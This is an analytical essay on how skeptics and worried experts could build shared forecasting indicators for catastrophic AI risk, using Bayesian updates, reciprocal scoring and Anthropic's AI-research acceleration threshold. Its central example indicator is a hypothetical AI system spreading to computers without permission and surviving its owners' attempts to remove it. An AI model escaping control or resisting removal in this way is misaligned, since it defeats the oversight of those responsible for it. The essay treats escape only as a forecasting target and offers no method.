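*By December 31, 2030, an AI system runs for at least 30 days on computers it has no permission to use, while their owners or a government are trying to remove it, and no person told it to spread.*

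They can test this draft as FRI's question writers did, by imagining a misleading yes and a misleading no. A yes would be misleading if criminals had released an AI program with orders to copy itself, because that wouldn't show that AI does this unasked. The draft's last condition rules out this case. A misleading no is harder to prevent, because a company might remove an escaped system and tell nobody. FRI's writers also adjusted thresholds when an answer seemed too predictable. If the system had to survive for only an hour, both forecasters might expect a yes, and if it had to survive for five years, neither would.

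The wording should also require a prompt ruling, since the Louvre market showed that a late confirmation barely changes anyone's views. The two forecasters could set a deadline of 60 days after a credible report.

That ruling may depend on private company records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a partial model. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. A judge of C could have similar access, publish a yes or no, and describe the kinds of evidence withheld.

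Someone outside the AI company should judge whether the indicator has been met. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. For questions with no obvious source of truth, *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a "resolution council" that gives its best judgment. The skeptic and the concerned forecaster could each name one member, and those two members could choose a third.

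### Four numbers from each person

Each forecaster now gives a probability for C and three for U: today's, the one after a yes and the one after a no.

| | U today | Chance of C | U if C happens | U if C doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 20% | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 5% | 12% | 0.42% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | | 23 | 9.6 |
| Concerned forecast divided by skeptic's | 20 | | 2.9 | 24 |

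The forecasts have to be consistent. If the skeptic had said he would go to 30% after a yes, that case alone would contribute 5% of 30%, or 1.5%, which is more than his total of 1%. FRI calculated the forecast after a no instead of asking for it, but asking is a useful extra check. Many skeptics would probably say that a quiet few years wouldn't change their minds, but this one can't go to 12% after a yes and stay at 1% after a no, because those forecasts, weighted by the 5% chance of a yes, average 1.55%.

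Both forecasters expect the gap in percentage points to shrink. It would widen to 23 points if C happened and narrow to 9.6 if it didn't. The concerned forecaster gives C a 40% chance, which makes the average expected gap about 15 points. The skeptic thinks C is unlikely, so his average is about 10.

The ratio of the concerned forecast to the skeptic's changes in the opposite way, falling from 20 to about three if C happens and rising to 24 if it doesn't. So someone who measures disagreement in percentage points will expect the forecasts to converge if C doesn't happen, while someone who measures it in ratios will expect them to converge if it does. On FRI's measure, which combines both kinds of gap, the disagreement falls by about half whether or not C happens, so VOD is about 49% of its maximum. The best real question in 2023 reached about 5% for the median pair.

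C is also informative for each of them separately, at about 9% of maximum VOI for the concerned forecaster and 21% for the skeptic. These scores are high because the numbers are invented. It makes sense to rank real candidates by the lower of their two scores, so that a signal scoring 5% for both camps ranks above one scoring 15% for one camp and zero for the other. Researchers should also check whether removing any single unusual answer changes the ranking.

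The four numbers also show where the concerned forecaster and the skeptic disagree. By Bayes' rule, they imply that she gives C a 70% chance if catastrophe is coming and he gives it 60%, so the two nearly agree on that. If catastrophe isn't coming, she gives C a 32.5% chance and he gives it only 4.4%, so she thinks a harmless escape is much more likely than he does. Evidence about smaller escapes could narrow that difference before 2030.

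A 2022 paper on existential risk by Karger and colleagues proposes ranking questions by a different measure, the *Evidence Ratio*. This is the difference between the average forecast after a yes and the average after a no, divided by the typical spread of forecasts within each case. A question scores well when those averages differ widely and people agree more closely within each case. The ratio is about 1.6 in this example, but it would be the same if both people thought C had a one-in-a-million chance, so it can't be used on its own to distinguish a crux from a red flag.

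### Old incidents and the cost of mistakes

Before relying on C, the two camps could test it on past incidents. They might pick 20, such as the fake accounts of July 2026, and ask each camp's judge to decide separately whether each incident would satisfy a scaled-down version of the rule, with an hour in place of 30 days. If the judges disagreed on six of the 20, the wording would need more work. The test would take little effort, and it would reveal vague terms such as "trying to remove it" before anything depended on how the judges read them.

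They could also test whether small escapes tend to come before small disasters, such as AI incidents that cost at least $10 million, and calculate a noise-to-signal ratio as economists do. This test is weaker because a careless company might have both more escapes and more accidents, even if neither predicts catastrophe.

People can also practise asking good questions. Karger and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests using games such as Battleship, where a computer can work out the most informative question at every turn. Comparing players' questions with the computer's would show who searches efficiently, though not who understands AI.

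Economists use loss functions to choose an alarm's threshold, and the two forecasters can use the same idea to decide how to respond. Suppose that a temporary halt to the largest training runs would prevent the catastrophe but do 11% as much harm as the catastrophe would. The halt is then worth doing only if the risk is above 11%. Today the concerned forecaster wants the halt and the skeptic doesn't. If C happens, their forecasts rise to 35% and 12%, so both want it. If C doesn't happen, their forecasts fall to 10% and 0.42%, so neither does. They would agree about what to do in both cases while still disagreeing about the risk.

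That works only because 11% lies between 10% and 12%. If the halt were worthwhile at 5%, the concerned forecaster would still want it after a quiet 2030. The costs of real policies aren't known this exactly, and no halt would be certain to work.

A lower threshold suits a less drastic response. Suppose the system had to survive for only three days. The skeptic might give that a 15% chance, and raise his probability of catastrophe to 4% if it happened. He would still oppose the halt, but he could support a measure that is worthwhile at a 3% probability, such as compulsory reporting of escapes. So the camps could agree on two thresholds, with a more drastic measure attached to the higher one.

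### Promises and revisions

The two forecasters should then publish their four numbers with their names and a date. They should also list every exception they want to reserve, because neither can add one later. The skeptic might say that an escape won't count if researchers had removed the system's safeguards to study it. The concerned forecaster might say that she won't be reassured if companies stop reporting incidents.

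Publishing a forecast for the years in between would also help. If the concerned forecaster thinks C is equally likely in each year from 2027 to 2030, and would find it equally alarming in any of them, two years without C should lower her forecast from 20% to about 16%. Without these interim forecasts, she could say at the end of 2028 that it was too early to update, and at the end of 2030 that she had updated long ago.

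FRI has published questions but no promises of this kind. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put their ultimate question and four of the best indicators on the forecasting site Metaculus. They added paired questions about how likely extinction would be if each indicator happened and if it didn't. Anyone can check whether the crowd's forecasts move as it predicted. But the crowd has no reputation to lose, and its members change over the years, so its forecasts can't really serve as promises. FRI has also proposed going back to its own forecasters as questions resolve in 2030.

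A signal may stop being useful before its deadline. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by then, so they could no longer measure improvement. The camps should review their signals on a fixed date each year. They could replace a saturated test, but the old question should run to its deadline under the old rules. Otherwise, the losing side will tend to find faults in the wording. Running the old and new versions side by side for a year would also show whether the replacement measures the same thing.

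### Combining several signals

If two signals each have a likelihood ratio of 5 and are independent once we know whether catastrophe is coming, their combined ratio is 5 × 5, or 25, which would raise the skeptic's probability of catastrophe from 1% to about 20%. If the second signal always appears when the first does, the combined ratio is still 5 and the skeptic's probability rises only to 4.8%.

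Most real pairs lie somewhere between. The general rule is

$$\text{combined ratio} = \frac{P(A \mid U)}{P(A \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, U)}{P(B \mid A, \text{not } U)}$$

where the second fraction is the strength of signal B for someone who has already seen signal A. Suppose each signal has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the hits are independent, but half of A's false alarms also set off B, the second fraction is 50% divided by 50%, or 1. B then adds nothing, even though it often fails to appear when A does. Two safety tests that the same harmless quirk can trigger would behave like this.

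McCaslin and colleagues' data show that multiplying the effects of separate warning events can greatly overstate their combined effect. Taken separately, their four main warning events would have multiplied superforecasters' forecasts by averages of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. The product is over 1,400, which would raise the average forecast from 0.25% to more than 350%. When FRI asked about all four happening together, the factor was 10.7. Part of the difference arises because single extreme answers inflated two of the averages and because probabilities can't keep multiplying as they approach 100%. But forecasters also seem to have treated the events as overlapping evidence.

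Asking about every combination of signals avoids this problem, but four yes-or-no signals have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. The camps need a simpler rule for longer lists.

One possibility is a composite index like the ones economists use for recessions. Karger and colleagues (2022) favour indicators that are each closely related to the outcome but not to one another. But an average can hide a sharp rise in one danger. Suppose an index averages five danger scores, four of them at 50 and one, for AI escapes, at 20. If the escape score jumps to 100 while each of the others falls to 30, the index stays at 44. Skeptics and worried experts would also have to agree on how to weight the scores.

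A short list of separate triggers is easier to understand, and a skeptic can see exactly which one has fired. But every extra trigger is another chance of a false alarm. If five independent triggers each have a false-alarm rate of 10% and a hit rate of 50%, the results are:

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one trigger fires | 97% | 41% | 2.4 |
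| At least two fire | 81% | 8% | 10 |

For two camps that distrust each other, a list of about five triggers, with an alarm that goes off when two are met, seems better than an index. Overlap among the triggers would make the real ratio lower than 10. An index might still be useful for tracking gradual changes, such as how much work companies hand over to AI.

### Judging what nobody can check for decades

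Some important questions, such as whether governments responded adequately to an AI disaster, have no answer that anyone can look up. The usual solution is to have an expert panel decide, and several of FRI's questions rely on one. The verdict then depends heavily on who is on the panel, and panelists lose nothing by answering lazily or favoring their own side.

Reciprocal scoring is meant to give forecasters a reason to be careful. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues put accurate forecasters into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research a question honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

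A June 2021 test of the method used questions that would resolve within four weeks, about things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases. After exclusions, it had 1,284 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for prizes for being closest to the truth, another for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that prizes would go to people at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against the truth.

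The method therefore gets people to make an effort, at least on short questions. Karger and colleagues then had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' estimates largely converged, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt. The 2022 paper warns that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception.

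Conformity is the greater danger in the AI dispute. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about being right and about being close to others, so their best report is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. Suppose our two forecasters care three times as much about being close to others as about being right, and both expect a median of 4%. The concerned forecaster, who believes 20%, would report (20 + 3 × 4)/4, or 8%, and the skeptic, who believes 1%, would report 3.25%. The gap between them would shrink from 19 points to less than 5 without either changing their mind.

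The model avoids this by assuming that people's own estimates are also their best guesses of what others will say. That assumption is plainly false for AI risk, where both camps know that the other disagrees, though it may be reasonable for oil prices. Karger and colleagues also discuss private information, which a forecaster would have reason to ignore if the other team probably lacks it. Their remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Larger teams don't help when everyone has the same facts and interprets them differently.

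A better use for reciprocal scoring would be to have each camp predict the other's published updates. If the skeptic's forecast is 12% after the indicator resolves yes, the organisers would reward the concerned forecaster for a guess close to 12%. They would not score her own forecast, so she would have no reason to distort it. FRI has already asked superforecasters to estimate what worried experts believe. Doing this in both directions, with prizes, would test whether the camps understand each other, though not which of them is right.

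### Company thresholds as triggers

AI companies' safety policies already specify abilities or events that should trigger extra precautions, before anyone knows whether they will occur. But a company usually sets the threshold, holds the data and decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and skeptics have no part in this.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the pace of progress could double, so that one year brings as much as two would have before, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In the second case, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling.

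In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. Using the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

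On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced in an amended securities filing that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the filing on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had shown.

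METR's own estimate also depends on how one measures. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Several reasonable wordings of the same trigger would therefore have had different results:

| What the trigger could have required | Had it fired by early December 2026? |
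|---|---|
| Anthropic expects a doubling | Yes, on November 10 |
| Anthropic finds a doubling in current models | No |
| METR's main estimate is about 2 | Yes |
| All of METR's estimates are at least 2 | No, the lowest is 1.1 |
| METR's estimate including other companies' models is at least 2 | No, it is 1.4 |
| One model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers | No |

It makes sense to let expectations count because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waits for the results may act too late. But an outsider can't check an expectation the way they can check a benchmark result. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't include the names of the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects and when, and METR couldn't publish the company's forecasts for those models. A skeptic learns mainly that Anthropic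 believes its research will speed up, which many skeptics assumed it believed already.

A shared trigger could use both kinds of evidence in stages. An expected doubling would set off modest measures, such as an outside review with full access to the forecasts, and an observed doubling would set off more demanding ones. The company would have to state its expectation as a number with a date, so judges could score it later. If Anthropic had said in November that it expected a factor of 2.5 by June 2027, both camps could check that in seven months.

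The response needs to be worded as carefully as the trigger. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company has also replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a trigger harder to dispute, but skeptics and worried experts would want a say in any change made while the trigger was close to firing, and would want to be told when it fired. Two days after the November filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.
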